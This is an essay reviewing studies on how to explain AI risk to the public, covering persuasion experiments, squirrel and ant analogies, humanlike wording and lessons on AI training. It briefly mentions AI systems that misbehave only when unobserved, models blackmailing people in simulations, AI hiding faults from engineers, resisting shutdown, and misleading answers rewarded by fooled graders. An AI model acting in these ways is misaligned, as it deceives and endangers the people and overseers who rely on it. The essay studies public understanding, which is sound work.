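Randomised experiments on other subjects support the idea that people new to a subject change their views more. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans spend about six minutes writing a story about their own lives after something had gone wrong, with an AI system suggesting how to continue. In one experiment, the story was set after cuts to research training had led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. Other participants read a ready-made story about medical research or wrote about something unrelated. Writing the personal story raised support for science funding by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading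 the ready-made one among people who knew little about the subject, but there was almost no difference among those who knew more.

Their second experiment, about cyberattacks on satellites, also showed larger effects among people who knew less, but the evidence for that difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. These results concern policy support and how close a danger feels, and people again rated their own familiarity. In the Bryson Gillette survey, self-rated knowledge was a poor guide to real knowledge of AI, so a proper test would measure what people know before they receive any explanation.

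### News articles and videos

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential threats, tested the effect of real news coverage. She recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50, and each group read or watched one item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

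In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each. All seven raised the average estimate. The largest rise, 11 points, followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book discussed at Harvard. Items from CNBC and CNN raised it by 9 points, and items from *The Economist* and a Fox News video by about 8. A Fox News article and a second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it least, by about 4 points. Concern also rose, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

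Neither test had a comparison group, and participants knew what they had just read about. This matters most for the measure called awareness. Before and after the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, and they counted as more aware if AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. In the first test, 40% of people met that standard on average. But people who have just read an article about AI causing extinction would be expected to think of AI as a possible cause a minute later, so their answers show that they noticed the article's subject.

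The rule for counting successes also inflates them. The first test counted an increase in someone's estimate as an effect, but counted a decrease as "no effect", the same as no change. Under that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people without mentioning the 15% who moved in the opposite direction. The average changes don't have this problem, because decreases offset increases.

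The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But two articles in the same magazine produced rises of 11 and 4 points, a difference that trust in the outlet can't explain, though chance could explain much of it. With 50 people per item and the same assumed scatter of 15 points, the highest and lowest rises among seven equally persuasive items would typically differ by almost 6 points, and the actual difference was 7.

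Videos worked better than articles in the first test. In the second, the Fox News video raised estimates more than the Fox News article, but the article raised concern slightly more (0.9 points versus 0.7). So it is still unclear whether explanations work better as videos or as articles.

### Three minutes of reading, or eight pages

Noah Wilson, who works on explaining AI risk to the public, compared four texts that took about three minutes to read. He tested them on 100 people, of whom 20 were friends and family. The texts were:

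- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally and may come to resist being turned off
- an analogy with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it
- a story in which companies keep training away bad behaviour until their AI systems misbehave only when nobody will notice

Afterwards, 79% of readers said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation. These figures are much higher than anyone else's, probably mainly because Wilson asked people how the reading had changed their views without asking for those views beforehand. When Graham and Coppock asked a question of that kind about the Minnesota legislator, people used it to express what they already thought. Wilson's friends also had a reason to give encouraging answers.

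The story did best on both measures and the explanation of literal goals did worst. Wilson says the differences were not statistically significant, but he reads a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* of 0.228) as evidence that the material moderately affected people's concern. That statistic measures how much the results for the four texts differed, so it would be zero even if all four had greatly increased concern by the same amount. With 100 people in four groups, chance alone tends to produce a value of about 0.18, and the value for support for regulation was 0.176. Wilson's pilot therefore gives no good reason to prefer the story to the explanation, although a larger experiment with the same texts would be worth running.

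Hou and colleagues gave 97 people much more to read, seven or eight pages of excerpts about catastrophic AI risks, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and simulations in which AI models used blackmail. They asked one identical question before and after the reading, which was whether AI is good or bad for society. The answers became clearly more negative, so a single session, which took participants 38 minutes on average, can change people's general opinion of AI.

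Hou and colleagues called their result on loss of control inconclusive, because average agreement hardly changed. The questions had changed, though. Beforehand people considered fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group in the experiment, and it fell least among people who had read the alarming articles:

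| What people read | Change in agreement (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Alarming articles | −0.14 |
| Neutral articles about chatbots | about −0.35 |
| Neutral articles about recommendation systems | about −0.72 |

As with the questions on safety testing, the fair comparison is between groups. That comparison suggests the alarming articles raised concern about loss of control by about 0.2 points compared with neutral articles about chatbots. The estimate is rough, partly because the reading quiz excluded 16% of those who read about chatbots but only 3% of those who read the alarming articles.

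### Are longer explanations better?

The studies that asked for a probability look like this side by side:

| Format | People | Average rise (points) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few lines of argument, 2024 | 500 | 1.3 | A sham text, not subtracted |
| A news article or video, 2022 | 500 | 6.8 | None |
| A news article or video, 2023 | 350 | 4 to 11, by item | None |
| An hour-long event, 2026 | 89 | 6 | None |

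A full article seems to move people more than a few lines do, which is plausible because it has room for examples and answers to obvious doubts. But an hour-long event at Harvard raised estimates by no more than one article or video did. The Harvard audience already knew a lot about the subject, and estimates rose by 12 points among people with little prior familiarity, so a long event might do better with a less prepared audience.

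The questions also differed, so the same person could answer each one differently without changing their mind. AI Impacts asked what would happen if humanity developed very advanced AI, the Observatory asked about the next century, and people taking the Harvard survey were told to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

In the Observatory's own tests, longer articles tended to make more people list AI as a cause of extinction, but the relationship was weak for videos. There were exceptions, such as an article in *The Washington Post* that did much worse than one of similar length in *Salon*. The long and short articles also differed in content, so the longer ones may simply have been better. A clean test of length would cut one explanation to several lengths and randomly assign people to the versions.

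Short texts can also have little effect when researchers use a proper comparison group to account for what people would have said anyway. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey that told randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. Being told that the change was close barely increased people's worry. This is only indirect evidence about explanations of AI risk, because the survey was about unemployment and a date is not an explanation.

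### How long does the effect last?

Nobody asked participants in the AI Impacts, Harvard, Observatory or Wilson studies for their views again a few weeks later. The best available guide to whether such effects last is an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,567 Americans to read one of five real articles, on subjects such as climate change and a flat tax, or no article. They asked everyone the same policy questions immediately, then again after 10 and 30 days.

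The articles moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which Coppock and colleagues describe elsewhere as 10 to 20 percentage points. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the gap between readers and the comparison group had shrunk by about half after 10 days and changed little from then to day 30. Democrats, Republicans and independents changed their opinions by similar amounts.

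The month's delay also reduces the concern that participants only said what the researchers wanted to hear. People are less likely to remember what was expected of them 30 days after reading an article than a minute after. About 69% of participants answered the last survey, with no clear difference between those who had read an article and those who had not.

If estimates of AI risk faded in the same way, the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first test would shrink to about 3.4 points after 10 days, and the real effect could be smaller because the test had no comparison group. But these estimates may fade faster. Coppock's experiment measured policy support on subjects that people had heard politicians argue about for years, and a guess about the end of humanity may change more easily and return to its earlier level sooner.

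The type of message may also affect how long its effect lasts. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, proposed that effects fade quickly when a message only reminds people of something they already know, and last longer when it gives them new information. If he is right, the effect of explaining how training goes wrong could outlast that of a warning about extinction, even if the warning had a larger effect at first. To test this for AI, researchers would need to ask people after a month to explain the argument again, as well as how worried they are. This needn't be expensive, as Coppock and colleagues paid their participants a dollar for each survey.

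## Do comparisons with squirrels and other animals help?

Squirrels could not control humans, because they cannot foresee what humans will do. By the same reasoning, people may be unable to control an AI system far more intelligent than they are. The comparison takes ten seconds to explain and requires no knowledge of computers, so it suits interviews and casual conversation. Nobody seems to have tested whether it improves understanding. Research on other analogies suggests that it can show why a large gap in intelligence matters, but it cannot explain why an AI system might have the wrong aim, and it can leave people with new misconceptions.

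### Squirrels, sparrows and chess players

Interviewers often ask Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody could control superintelligent AI, how such a system would kill everyone. He replies that they are really asking how he would do it. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he pointed out that squirrels know nothing about guns or traps, so they could not describe how humans might wipe them out. He made an earlier version of the comparison in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, saying that squirrels plotting to kill humans would never consider the methods that humans can think of.

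Both versions are about prediction. One of the 2026 interviewers, Konstantin Kisin, used the squirrels to make an argument about control, saying that "a race of squirrels cannot indefinitely control a race of humans". Yampolskiy said he liked that. Fridman had used the example differently, imagining squirrels living contentedly in a zoo without knowing it was a zoo.

Other writers have made similar points with different animals, or with none:

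- Apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version the "gorilla problem".
- Sparrows. In a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sparrows go looking for an owl chick to raise as their servant, before anyone has worked out how to tame an owl.
- Cats. In *AGI Analogies* (2018), two cats agree not to run across a room, and a person breaks their agreement with a laser pointer. The cats don't even recognise this as an attack.
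- Chess. A novice can predict that a master will win but not which moves the master will play. If the novice could predict the moves, as Yampolskiy says, the novice would be just as good.

The chess version makes the point about prediction most precisely, but it doesn't persuade everyone. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* says its writer had heard the comparison many times and remained unmoved. He found it laughable to stretch something as narrow as chess to cover every human activity, and a chess program is easy to think of as a tool, like a calculator.

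### What an analogy carries across

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explained how people interpret analogies. They match the objects in a familiar situation to those in a new one, then carry over the relations between the objects but not the attributes, which each describe a single object.

Her main example is that an atom is like the solar system. The nucleus stands for the sun and the electron for a planet, so:

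REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) → REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus)

The sun is also yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. People leave out some relations too. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls the systematicity principle. Mass is part of the reason planets go round the sun, but heat isn't.

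The squirrel comparison has a connected system of its own:

MUCH SMARTER (humans, squirrels)
→ causes CANNOT PREDICT (squirrels, humans)
→ causes CANNOT CONTROL (squirrels, humans)

Substituting people for the squirrels and an AI system for the humans gives a short causal argument. But listeners know many other things about squirrels, and some of that knowledge leads to mistakes.

| Squirrels and humans | People and advanced AI | Mistake it invites |
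|---|---|---|
| Squirrels cannot foresee guns or traps | People may not foresee an AI system's methods | None: this is the point |
| Humans are smarter in almost every way | AI may be far ahead at some things and behind at others | AI is harmless until it beats people at everything |
| Humans are bigger and have hands | AI is software | AI needs a body to be dangerous |
| Squirrels did not make humans | Developers build, train and test AI | People have no say in what AI is like |
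| Evolution gave humans hunger, fear and ambition | Training shapes an AI system's aims | AI will want what people want |
| Humans mostly leave squirrels alone | Nobody knows | AI will leave people alone |

Irrelevant facts can easily get into the comparison, as happened when Kisin restated it. He went on to say that humans would take over because they are "a lot bigger and smarter than squirrels". Being bigger has no part in the argument, just as being hotter has none in the atom example. Kisin presumably didn't think that AI is large, but a listener who already believes that a machine without a body cannot hurt anyone could reasonably decide that the comparison fails on that point.

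The squirrel comparison also does too little to show that people must be able to predict a system in order to control it. In an article he co-wrote for the magazine *Nautilus*, Yampolskiy makes the case without animals, arguing that controlling a superintelligent system would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to check those explanations and predictions. He gave an example on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). A tool that books flights can go wrong in a few obvious ways, such as choosing a flight that arrives too late, and its makers can test for each. Nobody could list all the ways a system that invents new physics might go wrong.

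But people do control others whose actions they can't predict. The owner of a football club can sell a striker without knowing what he will do next, as long as the owner is right that the striker can't block the sale. Yampolskiy answers that humans can restrain one another because they have roughly equal power and intelligence, so a group can always manage an individual, and that a very large gap would end this. This claim is narrower and better than "unpredictable things are uncontrollable". An explanation that used squirrels should say that the danger is the smarter party finding a way around the particular control that the weaker party relies on.

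### The mistakes it invites

The biggest mismatch is that squirrels did not build humans. After hearing about the squirrels, Kisin asked whether developers could write the preservation of humanity into the system's basic code. Yampolskiy could not use the squirrels to answer this sensible question, because they never had the chance to write anything into us. He had to drop the comparison and talk about training.

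Other people reject the comparison outright for this reason. One commenter on *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, which criticises several attempts to explain AI risk, objected that orangutans did not invent humans. He thought human evolution gave roughly no evidence about AI, because companies make AI so differently. He has a point, since an analogy can make a claim clear, but whether AI would escape control depends on facts about AI.

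A listener who does accept the comparison may become fatalistic instead, because squirrels never had a say in whether humans existed. People can still decide what to build. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* addresses this by describing what earlier animals could have done. If they had stopped humans from becoming so intelligent, or had made sure that humans cared about animals, they could have prevented factory farming. Bostrom's fable also includes the decision, since the sparrows choose to bring home an owl. But owls eat small birds, so his version encourages the idea that AI is dangerous only if it is hostile.

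One problem with the comparison is that squirrels are doing fine. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, in reply to Bostrom, that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. The argument covers cases where each side has some power over the other, so it may not apply to a gap as wide as the one between squirrels and humans. Yampolskiy thinks that indifference would be deadly anyway. An AI system might cool the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and people would die as a side effect. Similarly, a builder who clears a wood for a car park can kill the squirrels in it without disliking them.

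The choice of animal also affects which outcome the comparison suggests. Gorillas are endangered, people farm chickens by the billion, and some dogs have health insurance. All are far less intelligent than humans and none controls us, but what happens to each depends on what humans want from it. The gap in intelligence explains why the weaker side would have little say, but the outcome depends on the stronger side's aims, and comparisons with animals can't show where an AI system's aims come from.

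Ranking squirrels, humans and AI on a single scale can also hide how uneven their abilities are. Squirrels, for example, are better than humans at remembering where they buried thousands of nuts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will probably combine superhuman abilities in some areas with poor performance in others, including errors that few humans would make. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to be better than humans at everything may see a chatbot make one silly mistake and decide that the danger is decades away.

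### If humans obeyed ants

The squirrel comparison is about whether the weaker side could restrain the stronger. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that the weaker side has already succeeded, and ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants understand it. He describes the result through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve the ants.

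In the first scenario, humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant wanted them to, and an infection kills the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants so that they can spear the anteaters.

The next three memoirs describe safeguards against that sort of thing. In one, humans may study the world but must go on acting as before. In another, they may only pass on information, and they find that they can't explain infection to an ant. In the other, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and put whole planets to work protecting it. In the last, a council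 argues about what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that no version is completely satisfactory. Even an obedient superintelligence might be hard to instruct, because people might have no concepts for its options. This worry is less familiar than rebellion, and a story about ants conveys it well because a human writer can't give a direct example of an option that no human could think of.

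Conitzer is also unusually open about where his comparison fails. Ants and humans both evolved, while people create AI, but he sets this difference aside because he is asking what the end state would look like, however it came about. He warns that readers may sympathise with the humans in the memoirs, who stand for the AI. He also acknowledges that ants cannot learn what a fungus is, whereas people might follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough help. He doubts that they always could, and gives quantum physics as an example of a subject already near the limit of what people can grasp.

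He also points out that AI could threaten humanity without being as far above us as we are above ants. It might just be much faster, or much better at engineering. Animal comparisons hide this possibility, so someone who learned about the danger through a comparison with squirrels may think that nothing can go wrong until AI is that far above us.

### Do analogies change how people reason?

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people think with analogies or only borrow words from them. Someone who says electricity "flows" may be picturing water or just using the usual verb. Electricity suits this test because its problems have right answers, and no single analogy leads to all of them.

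In the water model, a battery is a raised reservoir, a wire is a pipe, and a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. Stacking one reservoir on top of another increases the pressure but placing them side by side doesn't, just as two batteries give a higher voltage in series but not in parallel. In the crowd model, current is a crowd moving along a corridor and a resistor is a gate. A second gate beside the first lets more people through, just as a second resistor in parallel lets more current through. Someone picturing water is more likely to think of the second resistor as one more obstacle.

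Learners made the errors these models predict. Those who already thought of electricity as water did better on batteries than on resistors, while those who thought of it as a crowd did better on resistors. The Gentners then taught people one model or the other. The crowd model helped with resistors, but the reservoir model did not give the expected advantage with batteries, apparently because many people didn't know how connected reservoirs behave.

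These experiments are more relevant here than most research on metaphor because they measured understanding. They show that a comparison can change people's conclusions, and that it introduces its own errors. Science-Education-Research's *Some examples from ECLIPSE of what students have said relating to electricity* lists another such error, by a student who compared electricity to water and thought that current slows down only at the resistor.

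People may also fail to use an analogy when they need it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews findings that a well-understood case can greatly increase insight into a new one, but that people often don't think of the earlier case even though they remember it. A surface resemblance tends to be what reminds them, though researchers later disputed these generalisations. If they hold, people may think of the squirrels when somebody mentions another animal, but not when a company's AI system hides a fault from its engineers.

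Studies of persuasion give weaker and more disputed results. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read about rising crime in a fictional city. The text called crime either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Readers of the beast version were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to suggest policing and punishment, while readers of the virus version were more likely to suggest social reform. Hardly any readers thought the metaphor had influenced them.

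*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments. The researchers added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences before they read the text. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the metaphors made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran further studies and again found an effect, so the dispute is partly about when a single metaphor matters.

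On average, metaphors have only a small effect on persuasion. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis by Sopory and Dillard (2002), put the correlation between using a metaphor and persuading the audience at about 0.07, roughly the difference between persuading 53 or 54 people in 100 and persuading 46 or 47. But a single word like "beast" is much less developed than a comparison that a speaker works through step by step, and agreeing with a policy is different from understanding a reason, so the electricity experiments are probably the better guide to what a squirrel comparison could do.

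### No direct test

No known experiment has tested the same explanation of AI risk with and without an animal comparison. The closest evidence is the AI Impacts survey, where the "second species" and "inferiority" arguments both ranked in the upper middle, but the ranking is too noisy to rely on.

The wording of the "second species" text may have made it less effective. Its example is an orangutan that can control juice with a stick, while humans can control the orangutan. Readers then have to consider whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* calls this one of the strangest passages its author had ever read, and recommends asking whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One commenter preferred the original question because it made him think about inventing something powerful. Even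 people who know the argument well disagree about which version works, so a middling result for one text is weak evidence about animal comparisons in general.

In a useful experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to read the squirrel version, the chess version or a plain statement of the same reasoning. They would then ask everyone to explain a failure in, say, a hospital's scheduling system. They should also ask whether developers could influence what an AI system aims for, since the squirrel version may lead people to answer no.

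### Does it matter if AI sounds alive?

Animal comparisons present AI as a creature, and critics of humanlike language worry that words such as "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public about what AI is. Hou and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026 on Americans with no background in computer science.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five sets of articles. Two sets were about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two were about recommendation systems. For each subject, the researchers edited three published articles into a humanlike version and a plain version. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth set, which 97 people read, contained the alarming articles in their original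 wording.

After exclusions, 175 people had read the humanlike articles on language models and 162 the plain ones. For recommendation systems, the numbers were 191 and 190. The table shows how average answers changed on three five-point scales, with the two topics combined.

| Outcome | Humanlike wording | Plain wording | Alarming articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about loss of control | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
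| Confidence in safety testing | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| View of AI's effect on society | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |

The questions behind the first two rows changed between rounds, so only the differences between groups mean much in those rows. The wording made almost no difference.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. Here a Bayes factor is

P(data if wording makes no difference) / P(data if it makes a difference)

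The results for loss of control were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, which also covered responsibility for harm and the replacement of human workers. It was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

A small effect is still possible. The calculation assumed that any real effect would typically be around half a point on these scales, so the result is stronger evidence against effects of that size than against smaller ones. Among people who read about language models, concern about loss of control fell by 0.12 points less with humanlike wording, but the evidence on that difference was inconclusive. The results also come from a single sitting, so they can't show what years of exposure to humanlike language might do.

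The alarming articles had a much clearer effect. Their readers ended up about half a point more negative about AI's impact on society, relative to everyone else. Their answers about who is to blame when AI causes harm hardly changed. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's claims may matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. If so, a squirrel comparison that changes people's minds probably does it by claiming a gap in intelligence, and making AI seem alive adds little.

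The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, before and after reading, and counted the humanlike phrases. They report strong evidence that the alarming articles led people to use more of these phrases. But their Bayes factor is 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

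## Does explaining how AI is trained end the belief that it follows built-in rules?

Nobody writes the code that decides how a modern AI system behaves, but Konstantin Kisin assumed that somebody does when he asked Yampolskiy whether developers could write the preservation of humanity into a system's basic code. Explaining how AI is trained ought to correct that assumption, and there is some evidence that hands-on teaching helps students explain why chatbots go wrong. But nobody seems to have tested whether explaining training changes what people believe about control. AI experts, who know how training works, still disagree about whether future systems will be controllable.

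### A rule against harm

The belief that AI follows built-in rules makes sense to people who have used a cash machine. If the bank sets a limit of £300 a day, the machine doesn't pay out more, whoever asks and whatever their reasons. Someone who thinks AI works the same way would conclude that a company can stop its AI from hurting people by adding a line of code that forbids it, and that if the AI hurts somebody anyway, a programmer forgot the line or somebody removed it.

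About two in five Americans agree that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and many picture chatbots in a way that fits this view. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's blog, describes a poll that asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Regular users did no better (27% were right). If a chatbot did follow a script, the company could simply remove the dangerous responses.

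### Where the behaviour comes from

Imagine a network with only one adjustable number, *w*. It multiplies whatever it receives by *w*, and its developers want it to turn a 2 into a 10. They start with *w* at 3 and measure the error by squaring the gap between the output and the target:

*w* = 3: (10 − 2 × 3)² = 16

*w* = 4: (10 − 2 × 4)² = 4

*w* = 5: (10 − 2 × 5)² = 0

An automatic procedure works out that raising *w* makes the error smaller, and raises *w* in small steps until it is close to 5. The 5 resulted from the developers' choices of the example, the way of measuring error and the procedure, but nobody typed it in.

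The network behind a chatbot has billions of such numbers, and it takes in and produces text. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game that takes players through the usual three stages of training:

1. The network predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 1% costs 4.6 and a probability of 50% costs 0.7, so the procedure adjusts the numbers to make real text more probable.
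2. The network imitates examples of good answers to questions.
3. The network produces several answers to the same question, and the better ones earn a higher score. People's preferences determine what counts as better, usually through a second network that has learned to predict them.

No one ever writes down what the chatbot will do when a customer asks for a refund. Its answer depends on all the numbers adjusted during training, taken together, and a programmer who opened the file would find only those numbers.

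### How a written rule gets in

Suppose a company wants its chatbot never to mislead a customer. To teach this rule, it can train the chatbot on examples of honest answers and have graders give misleading answers low scores. Misleading answers then become rarer, at least in situations that resemble the examples. But if a misleading answer fools the graders, they give it a high score, and training makes answers like it more common.

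The company can also put the rule into the instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation. The network processes those instructions as more text, and its training determines how much difference they make.

The company can also put a filter outside the network to check requests and answers. A filter that blocks every answer containing the word "poison" does work like the cash machine. But it will block advice to a parent whose toddler has eaten some berries if the advice uses that word, and let through a recipe for a poison that uses only the chemical's name. A filter based on meaning would make fewer of these mistakes, but developers usually have to train that too, so its behaviour is no more certain than the chatbot's.

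People who think that developers set rules for AI are partly right. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it also sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic would not need this precaution if it could give a model good values just by writing them down.

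Microsoft's draft code of conduct is an even clearer example of the gap between writing a rule and changing a model. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In a payroll program, a rule that precise would be almost ready to run as code. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so for now the rule exists only as text. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

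Even after training, a model may not do what its developers want. Hou and colleagues had some participants read about blackmail simulations in which models from several companies behaved in similar ways, although no programmer had written code to make them do so.

The obvious reply from someone who has followed this explanation is "then train it not to hurt anyone". This is a much better objection, because it no longer depends on built-in rules. But training can reward only what people or their tools can judge, and judging gets harder as AI systems do work that people struggle to check. Researchers disagree about how well developers can solve that problem.

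### What teaching about training has changed

No known experiment has tested whether members of the public still think AI follows built-in rules after being taught how it is trained. The closest studies measured other things.

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) came closest to measuring understanding. The researchers asked first-year computing students at a Finnish university how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text. For homework, the students trained a small language model in a web browser. They chose the training texts, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the output change from random characters into something like English. They then answered the same questions again, and the researchers sorted 162 students' answers by the reasons given.

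The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two mistaken explanations, that the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

There was no comparison group, but the course had not yet covered machine learning, so the homework probably caused much of the change. The result is still modest, since most of the students did not mention the data even though they had just trained a model themselves. The question was also very close to the exercise. A student who has watched a model produce gibberish because it had too little data will naturally think of the data. That student might still believe that a company can write in a rule against harm, and the test had no question about that belief.

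Explaining training may also affect concern about loss of control, but the experiment by Hou and colleagues offers only a hint of this. People who read about chatbots were almost 0.4 points more concerned, on the five-point scale, than people who read about recommendation systems, though Hou and colleagues did not test this difference themselves. One of the chatbot articles described training, which may have raised concern. But another said that nobody fully understands how these models work, and one of the three statements that people rated afterwards was that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. If chatbot readers' agreement with that statement alone was a little over a point higher, that would account for the whole gap. People may also find it harder to imagine losing control of Netflix's film suggestions than of a chatbot.

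Explaining why AI's risks arise seems to change people's trust little more than listing the risks does. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 Americans to different warnings about using chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The others read cards describing particular risks, and some of them first read cards explaining why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text by probability. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. Trust was a further fifth of a standard deviation lower when people also read about the causes, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.071). Reading about the causes also made no clear difference to how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

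Fan and colleagues compared 141 people who played their training game with 133 who watched a video about the history of AI. The players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55 out of 70 compared with 51. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to give it money or choose the hotel it promoted, their odds of doing so were 42% lower. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. These results don't cover beliefs about control, but they suggest that a lesson on training can affect what people do as well as what they say.

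*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is mildly reassuring for any communicators who worry that a mechanical explanation will make AI seem too simple to be dangerous. The researchers showed people a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. Everyone then rated how far the models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, made no difference to these ratings, while the companion video raised them. A follow-up with 604 people found the same pattern. But the result doesn't show whether the explanation changed the belief that AI follows built-in rules, because a person can think that a chatbot has no intentions and still wrongly believe that someone wrote rules for its behaviour.

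AI-literacy teaching often focuses on using AI well. This is useful, but a student can learn to check a chatbot's answers and still think that a programmer wrote them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop made students less likely to accept vague prompts suggested to them (51.5% accepted them, compared with 79.2% of students who had not attended). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that people read before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their opinions.

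### The greenhouse effect in 400 words

The best reason to expect more from explanations of training comes from research on climate change. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Michael Ranney and Dav Clark, 2016) found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works, though the explanation is short. Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light, and the warmed ground gives off infrared light. Greenhouse gases let visible light through but absorb infrared, so they slow the escape of heat.

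Lessons on this, lasting between 2 and 45 minutes, improved people's understanding and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that climate change is real. One version was only about 400 words long.

AI looks similar to climate change, because most people have an opinion about the danger without knowing the mechanism, and they can learn the outline in a few minutes. But Ranney and Clark also found that seven striking statistics increased acceptance of global warming without explaining the mechanism, and that misleading statistics reduced it. So the greenhouse explanation may have worked partly because it was good evidence, and other good evidence could work equally well.

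Explaining the greenhouse effect also leaves readers with less to be persuaded of than explaining AI training does. If greenhouse gases trap heat, then adding more of them should warm the planet. Someone who learns that developers train AI instead of writing out its behaviour still has to be persuaded that training can produce the wrong aim, and that a capable system could resist correction. A short account of training might therefore improve understanding a good deal but change risk perception little.

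Critics of this approach argue that a lack of facts is seldom the main reason people disagree with scientists. They call the opposite assumption the deficit model. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, surveyed 1,540 American adults. People who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change along the lines of their cultural values, and were no more worried about it overall.

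Ranney and Clark reply that surveys like this measure general knowledge of science. If hardly any respondents know how the greenhouse effect works, the surveys can't show what would happen if people learned it. That seems right, and an experiment is better evidence of the effect of learning than a correlation. The criticism is stronger against the hope that explaining AI will persuade everyone who rejects the warning. In the Rethink Priorities survey, few of those who rejected the 2023 statement did so because they thought AI would be under human control.

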